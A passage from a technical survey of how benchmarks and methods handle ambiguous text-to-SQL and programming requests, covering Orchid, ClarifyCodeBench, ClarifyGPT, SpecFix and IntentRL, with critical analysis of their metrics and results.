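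A single reference is fair when the wording allows only one interpretation. For example, a BIRD question asks for the number of molecules "with double bonded oxygen". The reference counts any molecule that contains an oxygen atom and a double bond, even if the oxygen isn't part of that bond. Both reviewer models used by Xu and colleagues accepted only the interpretation in which the oxygen is part of the double bond. BIRD should correct this reference rather than add a second, because accepting both results would give credit for a misreading.

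These arguments are much weaker for a question that is truly ambiguous. A program can compare a result with two stored results as reliably as with one. For the choices Xu and colleagues examined, only about a tenth of BIRD's development questions would need a second query, and a small edit to the existing query is often enough to produce it. People would still have to check the edits, since 58 of the 137 the authors reviewed did not pass.

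Benchmark authors can also keep a single reference and rewrite the question. Jin and Zhu did this for the French Grand Prix example, which now specifies races in any year and asks for the driver's identifier. The new version is fair to every system, but it no longer tests how a system responds when a user asks the shorter question.

Accepting either interpretation stops penalising a model for a valid choice, but it has a similar limit, because a model that chooses without saying so still gets full marks. Xu and colleagues propose giving credit when a model states its assumption and the alternative, with a separate reference query for each interpretation. The queries would be as easy to score as they are now, but a person or another language model would have to judge the statement, which would make scoring somewhat less reproducible than with a single reference.

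## What do models do with ambiguous programming tasks?

Models usually respond to an ambiguous programming task by writing one program, without asking what the user meant. To test this, researchers take a clear task that already has tests, then reword it or delete a detail so that it allows several interpretations. They usually keep the original tests, so a program counts as correct only if it follows the task's original meaning.

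Wu and Fard (2024) created *HumanEvalComm* by manually editing the task descriptions in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks. They made the descriptions ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, so that a model would need to ask a clarifying question before it could write the right code. HumanEvalComm doesn't label the exact ambiguity in each task, which makes it hard to tell which kinds of ambiguity models miss. Two benchmarks from 2026, Orchid and ClarifyCodeBench, add these labels.

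### What a single set of tests measures

One HumanEval task asks for the product of a number's odd digits. Orchid, which Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) present in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, contains a version that asks only for "the product of the digits". For the number 3526, the two programs give very different results:

```python
digits = [3, 5, 2, 6]
math.prod(d for d in digits if d % 2 == 1)   # odd digits only: 15
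math.prod(digits)                            # all digits: 180
```

The tests come from the original task, so only 15 passes. A model fails if it multiplies all the digits, as most people would. The score therefore measures how well a model infers what the task's author meant. It doesn't show whether the program fits the request as worded, or whether the model could have listed both programs. AMBROSIA stores a reference query for each interpretation, so it can give credit for either one and for finding both.

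If two interpretations are equally likely and a task's single set of tests accepts only one, even an ideal programmer who has to answer immediately will pass only half the time. If the tests don't distinguish between the interpretations, a program written for either one will pass, as with the earlier programs for removing duplicates.

### How Orchid makes a clear task ambiguous

Orchid has 1,304 tasks, each with four ambiguous variants, which makes 5,216 variants in all. Yang and colleagues illustrate the four types with these HumanEval tasks:

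| Type | Source of the ambiguity | Rewritten request, shortened | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word | Keep the strings that "contain given pattern" | The pattern is literal text, or a regular expression that can match many texts |
| Syntactic | The grammar | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | "It" is the sorted list or the original list |
| Semantic | A phrase | "Remove duplicate occurrences" | Keep one copy of each repeated number, or none |
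| Vagueness | A missing detail | "Return the product of the digits" | Odd digits or all digits |

The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the tasks by inserting one ambiguity of a given type. It then judged whether the result was natural and could lead to different programs, and tried up to five times if not. Reviewers then checked all the variants of 328 tasks, which took more than 246 hours. Half of these tasks come from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and half from BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely more on existing software libraries. Nobody individually checked the variants of the other 976 tasks, three quarters of the benchmark.

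Even some of the checked variants are barely ambiguous. In the lexical example, the function is still called `filter_by_substring`, which strongly suggests literal text. In the syntactic example, the second program sorts the list but doesn't use the sorted version, which few programmers would do. For the published input, both programs would also return the same list in standard Python, because it happens to store small whole numbers in order within a set.

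### How much accuracy models lose

Yang and colleagues tested six models released between 2023 and January 2025, which are now several generations old. Their main measure is pass@1, the chance that a single program from the model passes all the tests. Each model wrote five programs per request, so a task contributes 60% if three of them pass. These are the results on the HumanEval tasks:

| Model | Original score (%) | Points lost: lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
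|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 33.7 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 31.1 | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Vagueness lowered scores the most here, by 8.9 points on average. On the BigCodeBench tasks, semantic ambiguity lowered scores the most for every model, while syntactic ambiguity made little difference for any model except GPT-4. The type of ambiguity that hurts performance most therefore depends on the source of the tasks.

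Across all tasks and types of ambiguity, Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 7.2 points, or 16% of the original score. But GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench account for nearly half of the total loss, and without them the average is 4.4 points. GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points on every type, while no other model lost much more than 10 points on any type there. Such a uniform drop looks more like a fault in the test setup than an effect of ambiguity, although the scores alone aren't enough to be sure. Claude 3.5's loss of 31 points on syntactic ambiguity is also odd, because the same type changed its BigCodeBench scores by less than two points.

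Yang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity affects highly advanced models most, but that conclusion depends heavily on these outliers. DeepSeek-R1, the only tested model they class as a reasoning model, had the smallest drop on HumanEval.

On the HumanEval tasks, the models kept about 90% of their original score on average. If the interpretations had been equally likely, the models would have kept about half. Clues such as the function name probably helped them. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so a model may recognise a reworded task and reproduce the known solution. Reproducing it would look like a correct guess about the author's intention, but memorised solutions wouldn't help with a new request.

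### Do repeated answers agree?

Ambiguous requests also made the models less consistent. Yang and colleagues compared the five programs that each model wrote for the same request and counted a conflict whenever one program passed a test that another failed. On the HumanEval tasks, the share of pairs in conflict rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4, from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder, but only from 17% to 21% for Claude 3.5.

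Not all conflicts come from ambiguity, since they also occur on the clear tasks, where ordinary bugs are the most likely cause. The measure can also miss real differences, because it counts two programs as agreeing when they fail the same tests in different ways. CodeLlama's conflict rate on the BigCodeBench tasks even fell slightly, but the model passed so few tests there that the figure means little.

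Even with ambiguous requests, about 72% of GPT-4's pairs of programs had the same test results. A user who reran the request to check the first answer would often get a program that behaved the same way in these tests, whether or not it followed the interpretation they wanted.

### Do models notice the ambiguity?

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues asked five of the models whether a request was ambiguous and, if so, why. All except CodeLlama flagged most of the ambiguous requests, but they also flagged most of the clear ones. When a model flagged a request as ambiguous, it was right only about half the time.

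Each ambiguous variant has one clear original, so the published figures also include how often models wrongly flagged clear requests as ambiguous. On lexical ambiguity in the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4 flagged 79% of the ambiguous requests and about 64% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% and about 94%. Llama 3 70B showed the same tendency on AMBROSIA. Some of these false alarms may have been justified, because Yang and colleagues removed the input-output examples from the original tasks, and those examples often settle details that the text leaves open.

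GPT-4 then sorted the responses into four groups by how far they got: unaware of the ambiguity, aware of it, able to point to the ambiguous words, or able to offer interpretations or ways to clarify. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are consistently poor at locating the ambiguity because the third group rarely exceeds 23%. But responses that pointed to the words and also offered interpretations were counted only in the fourth group. For semantic ambiguity in the checked BigCodeBench tasks, 6% of Claude 3.5's responses were in the third group and 61% in the fourth, so about two thirds located the ambiguity. For syntactic ambiguity, the two groups totaled only 25%. Models therefore had trouble locating some types of ambiguity, but the weakness was less general than Yang and colleagues suggest.

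### Deleting a detail that the model can ask for

Unlike Orchid's accuracy test, *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a model ask which interpretation is meant. It takes 419 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems from online programming platforms, and makes them ambiguous only by deleting text. For example, "the square of A + B" may mean (A + B)² or A² + B, which give 25 and 7 when A = 2 and B = 3.

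Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each task. For each detail, they wrote a "key question" that a model should ask and an answer taken from the deleted text. They worked independently, then checked each other's edits and settled disagreements. They sorted the missing details into ten types, such as undefined terms, boundary cases, output format and tie-breaking rules.

The test then proceeds as follows:

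1. The model receives the shortened task and must either ask exactly one question or return its final code.
2. GPT-4o judges whether a question matches one of the key questions. It does this three times, and the majority decides.
3. If the question matches, the model receives the stored answer. Otherwise, it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point.
4. The exchange continues until the model returns code or reaches six rounds. The original hidden tests then score the code.

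The reply in step 3 could mislead a model that asks about a real gap the students didn't list, since the model gets a false assurance that the task is clear on that point. GPT-4o's matching of questions to the stored ones is otherwise fairly reliable, since its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on a sample.

### How ClarifyCodeBench scores the questions

The first measure, TKQR, rewards a model for asking the key questions early. A new key question in round *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 in the first round and about 0.63 in the second. The score is the total earned divided by the highest total possible in the number of rounds the model used. For example, if a task has two key questions, a model that asks something irrelevant in the first round and a key question in the second, then writes code, scores 0.63 / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.39.

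TKQR can reward a model for stopping too soon, because the highest total depends on how many rounds the model used. A model that asks one of three key questions and then writes code gets a perfect score of 1, even though two details are still missing.

The second measure, ORA, is meant to correct for this by scoring the number of rounds:

ORA = exp(−(*n* − *K*)² / 2σ²)

Here *n* is the number of rounds in which the model asks a question, *K* is the number of key questions plus one, and σ is about 0.425*K*. The extra one in *K* is for the final round, in which the model writes code, but *n* doesn't include that round. If a task has one key question and the model asks it and then writes code, *n* = 1 and *K* = 2, so the model scores 0.5 instead of 1. Low ORA values are therefore partly due to the formula.

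All 419 tasks are ambiguous, so neither score measures how often a model would interrupt users with unnecessary questions about clear tasks.

### Most models asked too little

On average, a task has 1.65 key questions. The last two columns below give pass@1 for the ambiguous task after the model had the chance to ask, and for the complete task:

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | After asking (%) | Complete task (%) |
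|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1 | 52.5 |

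Only Gemini asked more questions than the tasks needed, and many of its questions weren't about the deleted details. Reasoning before answering didn't lead Claude to ask more questions. It slightly raised Claude's score on the complete tasks but lowered its score on the ambiguous ones by about four points.

When a task lacked one detail, the best model asked the right question 30% of the time. When two were missing, models without reasoning asked about both in at most 8% of tasks, and when three were missing, the rate was almost zero. Models were much better at asking about units and numerical precision than about tie-breaking or the order of events. But this ranking is uncertain because some of the categories seem to contain only a few cases, judging by rates such as 66.7% (two in three) and 12.5% (one in eight).

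### How much of the loss does asking recover?

Fang and colleagues compared pass@1 under four conditions: the complete task, the ambiguous task without questions, the ambiguous task with questions, and an "oracle" condition in which the model receives all the key questions and their answers. Asking questions raised pass@1 on the ambiguous task. The oracle condition raised it further, to slightly below the score on the complete task, so the stored answers restore most of the deleted information.

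Dividing the gain from asking questions by the loss from ambiguity gives the share of the loss that asking recovers. This requires the score without questions, which Fang and colleagues give in a chart rather than in their results table. The table does show that 7.8 to 19.8 points of the loss remained when the models could ask questions.

Much of the score that the models kept can't be due to asking questions. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per task, so it wrote code without asking anything in at least 71% of tasks. It kept 78% of its score on the complete tasks, the same share as DeepSeek-V3.2, which asked about five times as many questions. In many cases, Claude must have guessed the deleted detail correctly or not needed it.

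The published examples of failure support the second explanation. In one task, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards and handles at most 100 requests, each of which adds or removes one card. The students deleted the sentence saying that the stack is never empty when a card is removed, but this still follows from the numbers in the task, so the task is not ambiguous. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack. Another task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text. The deleted example showed ABCBA as the answer for ABC, and the model's program would return ABCCBA. That program was wrong even without the example, because the task still included the word "shortest". Some of the measured loss therefore comes from removing helpful hints rather than from models choosing another valid interpretation.

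### Agents that work on whole projects

For coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps, clarification can recover much more. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 GitHub issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) and let agents question a user simulator that had the full text. The agents asked questions only when instructed to. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. These percentages don't show how much of the loss was recovered, because they leave out the score without asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes that score for 100 tasks based on paid freelance jobs from Upwork. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after questioning a simulated client and 75% with the complete requirements. Asking recovered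 (49 − 6) / (75 − 6), or 62% of the loss. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the share was 52%. The low scores without asking may partly reflect missing technical details, such as how the tests would start the program, because software that does the right job still fails if the tests can't run it.

### Do artificial prompts overstate the harm?

When researchers remove information from a prompt, the drop in success rate depends on the model but also on how much they remove and whether the tests check for it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed one to three randomly chosen kinds of information from GitHub issues, and one agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Real users don't leave things out at random. In 112 real issues that experts had rated as highly underspecified, software versions and settings were among the missing information in only 3%. It is less clear how often error information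 was missing, because the paper's table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, while its text reverses the two. The discrepancy matters because the agent's success was most strongly linked to error information.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real underspecified ones. The real issues contained more code, error messages and instructions for reproducing the fault, so the shortened versions are harsher on average, which supports the objection. But the researchers didn't test agents on the real issues, because those have no verified complete version to compare against. There is therefore no matching measurement of the harm natural omissions cause.

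Other features of these benchmarks make the loss look smaller than it would be on a new task. Function names give away the original interpretation in some Orchid tasks, and models may have memorized public problems. The loss in points is therefore a poor estimate of the effect on ordinary users. The finding that models seldom ask for clarification is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how much a missing detail lowers the score.

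Ambiguity also occurs in prompts that nobody has degraded. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) audited programs that had passed the official tests of several coding benchmarks. It found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks (26%) in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks written from scratch. A prompt counted as underspecified if it left out a requirement that the reference solution met but most models with passing programs skipped. This rule can overcount, since a model may understand an unstated requirement and ignore it because no test checks it.

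One of these tasks requires a flag that shows whether a log window is following the newest entries. If the window is at the end but automatic scrolling is off, the flag could reasonably be true or false. The reference solution sets it to false, but all 30 audited programs set it to true. They all passed because the official tests check the flag's starting value only with automatic scrolling on. Other software that relied on the flag could still behave incorrectly.

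## Does disagreement among sampled answers reveal an ambiguity?

Disagreement among sampled answers sometimes reveals an ambiguity. If a request has two interpretations, a model that answers it ten times may write some programs for each, even if it never mentions the ambiguity. However, a model often follows the same interpretation every time.

### Measuring disagreement

The system samples several programs for one request, runs them on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs into semantic clusters. For example, the two programs for removing duplicates from a list would fall into separate clusters if any input contained a repeated value.

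Semantic entropy measures how widely the programs are spread across the clusters:

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

Here *p*(*C*) is the share of programs in cluster *C*. If ten programs split 6 to 4, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten fall into one cluster, the entropy is zero.

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) treats a request as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above zero, so one deviating program is enough. A language model writes a few test inputs, and the system makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. If the sampled programs produce different outputs on these inputs, the model compares the programs and asks the user about the differences. It adds the user's answers to the request before writing the final program.

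When ten people answered the questions, GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8% on a version of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. When a user simulator answered them, the model's average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8%. But as Jia and colleagues point out, the simulator draws on the hidden tests, so its answers may also help the model fix ordinary mistakes. The gains therefore don't show how many of the flagged tasks were ambiguous.

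### Using the clusters to rewrite a task

SpecFix, the system that Jia and colleagues built, rewrites the task description without asking anyone. It relies on the input-output examples that most of these descriptions contain:

1. The model writes 20 programs, and SpecFix groups them into clusters.
2. SpecFix selects the largest cluster that passes all the examples. If no cluster does, the model corrects a program from the largest cluster until it passes.
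3. The model compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes a minimal change to the description, so that only the selected behaviour fits.
4. The model writes 20 new programs. SpecFix keeps the new description only if entropy has fallen and the programs match the examples better. It repeats the process up to three times.

One task was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". In 90% of its samples, DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of the consonants only. The other 10% swapped every letter and then replaced the vowels, as the example required. SpecFix added the word "Additionally" to show that these were two successive steps, and all the new programs were correct.

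Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP. SpecFix changed 24% of the descriptions, and pass@1 on those tasks rose by an average of 34%, or about 15 points. They report an absolute increase of 4.3% over all tasks, but that is the relative increase, and the absolute increase in their results averages 3.6 points. Descriptions rewritten with one model also raised the scores of the others by 9.6% on average, so at least some of the changes improved the wording in general.

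The clusters account for only part of this gain. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, pass@1 rose by 0.9% when SpecFix was set only to reduce entropy, by 4.2% when it was set only to match the examples, and by 6.8% when it was set to do both. Lower entropy means only that the model's answers agree on one interpretation, which may not be the one the user wanted.

### Programs also disagree because some are wrong

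A clear request can produce several clusters if some of the programs have bugs. Jia and colleagues also ran an automatic version of ClarifyGPT, which changed 36% of the HumanEval+ descriptions with GPT-4o, 18% with DeepSeek-V3 and 16% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The tasks were the same, so disagreement evidently depends on the model as well as the wording.

The Orchid results of Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the false alarms. On the clear HumanEval tasks, 14% of the pairs among GPT-4's five programs conflicted. When one program differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 pairs conflict, and when all five differ from each other, all 10 do. Between 14% and 35% of the clear tasks therefore had at least one conflict. ClarifyGPT's rule would have flagged all of these, although some may not have been clear, because Orchid leaves out the examples.

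A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss real ambiguities. DeepSeek-V3's 90–10 split on the vowel task gives an entropy of 0.33, the same as nine correct programs and one with a bug, so no threshold can separate these two cases.

Sampling from several models doesn't solve this problem either. When Yang and colleagues pooled programs from five models, 51% of the pairs conflicted on clear BigCodeBench tasks and 57% on ambiguous ones, so most of the disagreement was present before anyone added an ambiguity.

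### Models often agree on an underspecified task

Agreement among samples can be misleading too. For the request to delete "repeating" connections, all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 fell into one cluster and contradicted the example in the task. The entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have classed the request as clear. SpecFix found the problem only because it also checks programs against the task's examples.

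Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how often this happens. They used three rewritten versions of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. The ambiguous version allows several interpretations, the incomplete version omits one or more requirements, and the contradictory version contains requirements that conflict. They also used underspecified versions of the 164 tasks in HumanEval+ and of 182 LiveCodeBench problems. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which ten sampled programs all gave the same outputs on the benchmark's test inputs:

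| Task version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 59.8 | 50.3 | 73.0 |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 66.1 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 64.6 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| HumanEval+, underspecified | 86.6 | 76.2 | 89.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 50.0 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Richter and Papadakis call this agreement "semantic collapse", and describe it as detrimental if the shared behaviour fails the original tests. With GPT-4.1-mini, detrimental collapse affected 11% of the original MBPP+ tasks, 23% of the ambiguous ones, 32% of the incomplete ones and 50% of the contradictory ones. The model's ten programs agreed on 50.3% of the ambiguous tasks, so when they agreed, they failed the tests almost half the time. Across the three models, the rate of detrimental collapse on the rewritten MBPP+ tasks ranged from 23% to 55%.

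The other two benchmarks are weaker evidence of missed ambiguity. The HumanEval+ tasks kept their input-output examples, which often settle the meaning, and the sampled answers were usually correct when they agreed. On LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse was about as common on the original tasks as on the underspecified ones, which suggests that it came from the difficulty of the problems rather than from ambiguity.

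As with Orchid, the tests accept only the original meaning, so a "detrimental" program may be a valid answer to the rewritten task. One unmodified MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the tests accept only the largest integer. For a list with 3, 7.5 and a word, Claude's program would return 7.5 and the reference solution would return 3. Claude's interpretation is at least as natural, but the repeated answers would give a user who wanted the integer no sign of a second interpretation.

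### Would more samples help?

It takes many samples to rule out a rare interpretation. If a model chooses an interpretation with probability ε, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^*k*. For ten samples, this chance is 5% when ε is about 0.26, so ten identical answers are good evidence only against alternatives that the model would choose more than about a quarter of the time. Ruling out alternatives that it would choose more than 1% of the time, with the same confidence, takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that 300 samples per task would cost over $391 for MBPP+ with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten.

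With 25 samples, all the programs still agreed on 24 to 62% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks. The exact rates are somewhat doubtful. If samples are independent, each additional sample should reduce agreement by less than the one before, but Claude's agreement rate on the ambiguous tasks fell by 13.5 points from one sample to five and by 26.7 points from five to ten. Samples could be less independent if the model's provider reused stored responses. The researchers used different sessions and access keys to avoid this, but the published rates don't show whether that worked.

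Raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse on the original MBPP+ tasks from 15.1% to 10.3%.

### Questions based on disagreement can miss the point

Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations with GPT-4.1-mini. Clarification raised the pass rate on the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%. The pass rate on the original tasks was 75.8%, so clarification recovered 38% of the loss. It recovered 91% of the loss on HumanEval+ but only 4% on the contradictory MBPP+ tasks.

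After one round of questions on the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, detrimental collapse rose from 23% to 37%, partly because the questions cover only the differences between the sampled programs. If all the programs follow the wrong interpretation but differ in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists. The answer makes the programs agree, and the conversation ends with the wrong interpretation still in place.

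### Why Orchid found more conflict

Yang and colleagues emphasise that ambiguity makes repeated answers conflict, while Richter and Papadakis emphasise how often they agree. The two findings are compatible. Richter and Papadakis also found that inconsistency rose, to about 2.8 times its level on the original tasks, but much of the increase came from a minority of tasks. Orchid counts conflicting pairs of programs, so by the same arithmetic as before, GPT-4's rate of 28% on ambiguous HumanEval tasks means that all five programs agreed on between 29% and 72% of those tasks.

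Samples still agreed more often in the later study, where all five matched on 90 to 93% of the underspecified HumanEval+ tasks. One likely reason is that Orchid's tasks lack the input-output examples that the HumanEval+ tasks kept. Orchid's models are also older, so they may have made more ordinary mistakes or favored one interpretation less consistently. Orchid's measure misses some differences between answers, so it understates conflicts and doesn't explain the gap. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

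### Repeated SQL queries rarely show both interpretations

Sampling is no more reliable for SQL. Xu and colleagues sampled five answers from each model to each open request in 55 randomly chosen SpecBridge sets, using a prompt that asked only for SQL. For every model, the five answers included both interpretations in at most 14 sets (25%). When the prompt asked for assumptions and alternatives, a single response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 included both in 34 sets (62%).

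The second prompt invited alternatives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling. But it shows that asking directly for other interpretations can work better than waiting for one to appear by chance. Beam search had a similar weakness on AmbiQT, where it filled its lists with variants of one query.

### Checking the question and the queries

A model can also look for ambiguity in the question itself. Liu and Erdelt call this introspection and compared it with sampling on 300 BIRD-INTERACT tasks, which have 1,550 annotated ambiguities. Introspection took one call to the model. Sampling took two, one to write ten different queries and one to list the ambiguities they revealed. A combined method took three calls and pooled the questions from both.

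The table gives the percentage of annotated ambiguities that each method found, as a range over three open-weight models (GLM-4.5-Air, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B):

| Type of ambiguity | Number | Introspection | Sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which table or column a term means | 157 | 80–91 | 56–86 | 90–97 |
| Sort direction | 130 | 58–68 | 43–53 | 61–75 |
| Join type | 69 | 20–38 | 40–86 | 48–89 |
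| Missing values | 108 | 17–23 | 28–38 | 38–41 |
| Rounding | 115 | 5–10 | 4–15 | 9–19 |
| All types | 1,550 | 57–63 | 53–66 | 66–72 |

Introspection did better on unclear terms, and sampling did better on joins and missing values. One task was to write a function that calculates a vehicle's completion status. Using introspection, GLM-4.5-Air asked what format the result should have. After comparing sampled queries, it asked how to handle a total distance of zero, which would cause a division by zero.

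The combined method found more ambiguities than either method alone on all three models. It also did so on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, finding 61%, compared with 57% for introspection and 47% for sampling. But it asked 12 to 17 questions per task before removing duplicates, compared with 6 to 8 for introspection. When Liu and Erdelt repeated introspection ten times and merged the results, the open-weight models found 63 to 70%, only about three points less than with the combined method, so much of the gain probably comes from asking more questions. The case for looking at SQL is strongest for joins, where repeated introspection found only 32 to 51%.

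Disagreement among sampled answers helps only if the model acts on it. In 44% of the tasks with a rounding ambiguity, the sampled queries visibly differed in how they rounded. Yet when the model missed the ambiguity in these tasks, its response contained no question about rounding 87% of the time. The model may have treated the difference as too minor to mention, which would be reasonable for many users.

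The tasks contain about five annotated ambiguities each, so the comparison provides little evidence of how often either method would ask users about clear requests. In BIRD-INTERACT's full test, where the system also has to write the final query and can ask only a few questions, the combined method succeeded about as often as introspection alone. Most of the additional ambiguities that the combined method found count as non-critical in the benchmark.

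On AMBROSIA, Liu and Erdelt ran all the queries and kept one query for each distinct result. Qwen3.5-122B returned every interpretation for 7.2% of the ambiguous questions with introspection alone, and for 13.4% when they added the sampled queries. But precision fell from 44.5% to 20.9%, and the average list grew from 2.3 queries to 6.9. By a rough calculation from these averages, about nine in ten of the added queries matched no reference interpretation.

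## Can a system give every interpretation without adding wrong ones?

No published method does this reliably yet. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 find more interpretations than an ordinary prompt, but most also return more wrong queries or work best on the kind of ambiguity their developers prepared them for.

Listing more interpretations lowers precision because a question has only a few valid ones. If a system always returns three queries with different results, at most one can be correct for a clear question, so its precision is at most 1/3. For a question with two interpretations, its precision is at most 2/3. To do well on both kinds of question, a system has to judge how many interpretations each question allows. The four methods below do this in different ways.

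### Listing the interpretations in words first

The method that Saparina and Lapata call "disambiguate first, parse later" separates finding the interpretations from writing the SQL. Their example is a request for the rating of each hotel, in a database that has both official stars and guest reviews. The method works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B reads the question and the database and lists every distinct meaning in ordinary language. The list usually contains only the meanings the model prefers, such as the number of stars.
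2. A second copy of Llama, trained to fill gaps, reads the question and the list. It adds any missing interpretations, such as the guest reviews, or states that the list is complete.
3. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model for writing code, writes one query for each interpretation. Running the queries shows which ones are duplicates.

To train the gap-filling model, the researchers made about 5,000 examples with AmbiQT's synonym method. Llama rewrote each ambiguous question twice, once with each synonym, to produce two clear versions. For instance, "names of singers" became "stage names of singers". The researchers kept an example only if Qwen could write the correct query for both versions within five attempts. They then ran the queries for Llama's first list of interpretations and trained the gap-filling model to add any interpretation whose result was missing.

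The table shows coverage in percent:

| Method | AmbiQT | AMBROSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama writes all the queries at once | 12.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama lists interpretations, Qwen writes the queries | 26.0 | 16.9 |
| The same, with missing interpretations added | 53.2 | 18.8 |

Filling the gaps doubled coverage on AmbiQT, which has the kind of ambiguity the model was trained on, but added only 1.9 points on AMBROSIA. Most of the gain on AMBROSIA came between the first two rows, a change that also introduced a larger model to write the SQL. The larger model explains only part of that gain, because the full method still covered 10.9% of AMBROSIA with a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Weak SQL generation also limits the method. Qwen covered only 49.0% of the questions even when it was given AMBROSIA's human-written interpretations.

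No step in the method reliably removes wrong interpretations. The researchers asked Llama to review its own list and keep only the valid interpretations, but coverage on AMBROSIA fell from 16.9% to 5.9% because the model also discarded valid ones. They didn't report precision, and argued that users can ignore interpretations that don't apply. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* later reported that the method's precision on ambiguous AMBROSIA questions was 26.3%, so users would have to ignore about three in four queries.

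### Rewarding coverage and precision in training

The same two researchers then developed IntentRL, which trains a single small model to write each interpretation together with its query. They started with Qwen3 4B, which has four billion parameters, and trained it on 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 clear questions from AMBROSIA. For each question, the model writes 16 responses, each with up to five interpretations. A program runs the queries and gives each response a reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

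The reward depends on the type of question. Let *m* be the number of reference results that a response reproduces, *a* the number of reference queries and *p* the number of queries in the response:

- For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, *m*/*a*.
- For a clear question, the reward is precision, *m*/*p*.

If a question has two interpretations, a response with one of them earns 1/2 and a response with both earns 1. Adding two wrong queries to both correct ones still earns 1, so the reward for ambiguous questions doesn't discourage wrong additions. The reward for clear questions does, because one correct query earns 1 on its own but only 1/3 if the model adds two others.

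The model isn't told which type of question it is answering, so it has to learn to tell them apart. The training data contain more than twice as many clear questions as ambiguous ones. To correct this, the researchers repeated the ambiguous questions until there were three for every clear one. They also trained a model on the original mix, with these results in percent:

| Training mix | Coverage, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
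|---|---|---|---|
| Three ambiguous questions per clear one | 74.1 | 77.5 | 74.7 |
| Original mix | 9.2 | 85.0 | 81.7 |

With the original training mix, the model mostly learned to give one answer. Changing the mix raised coverage by 65 points and lowered precision by seven or eight points, a trade-off most users would probably accept.

Before training, the same model covered 3.8% of the ambiguous questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far larger model, covered 8.4% at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high, its highest setting, but its precision fell from 53.2% to 45.7%. Difficulty with SQL explains little of its low coverage, because it answered 82.2% of the clear questions correctly at high effort, compared with 88.7% for IntentRL.

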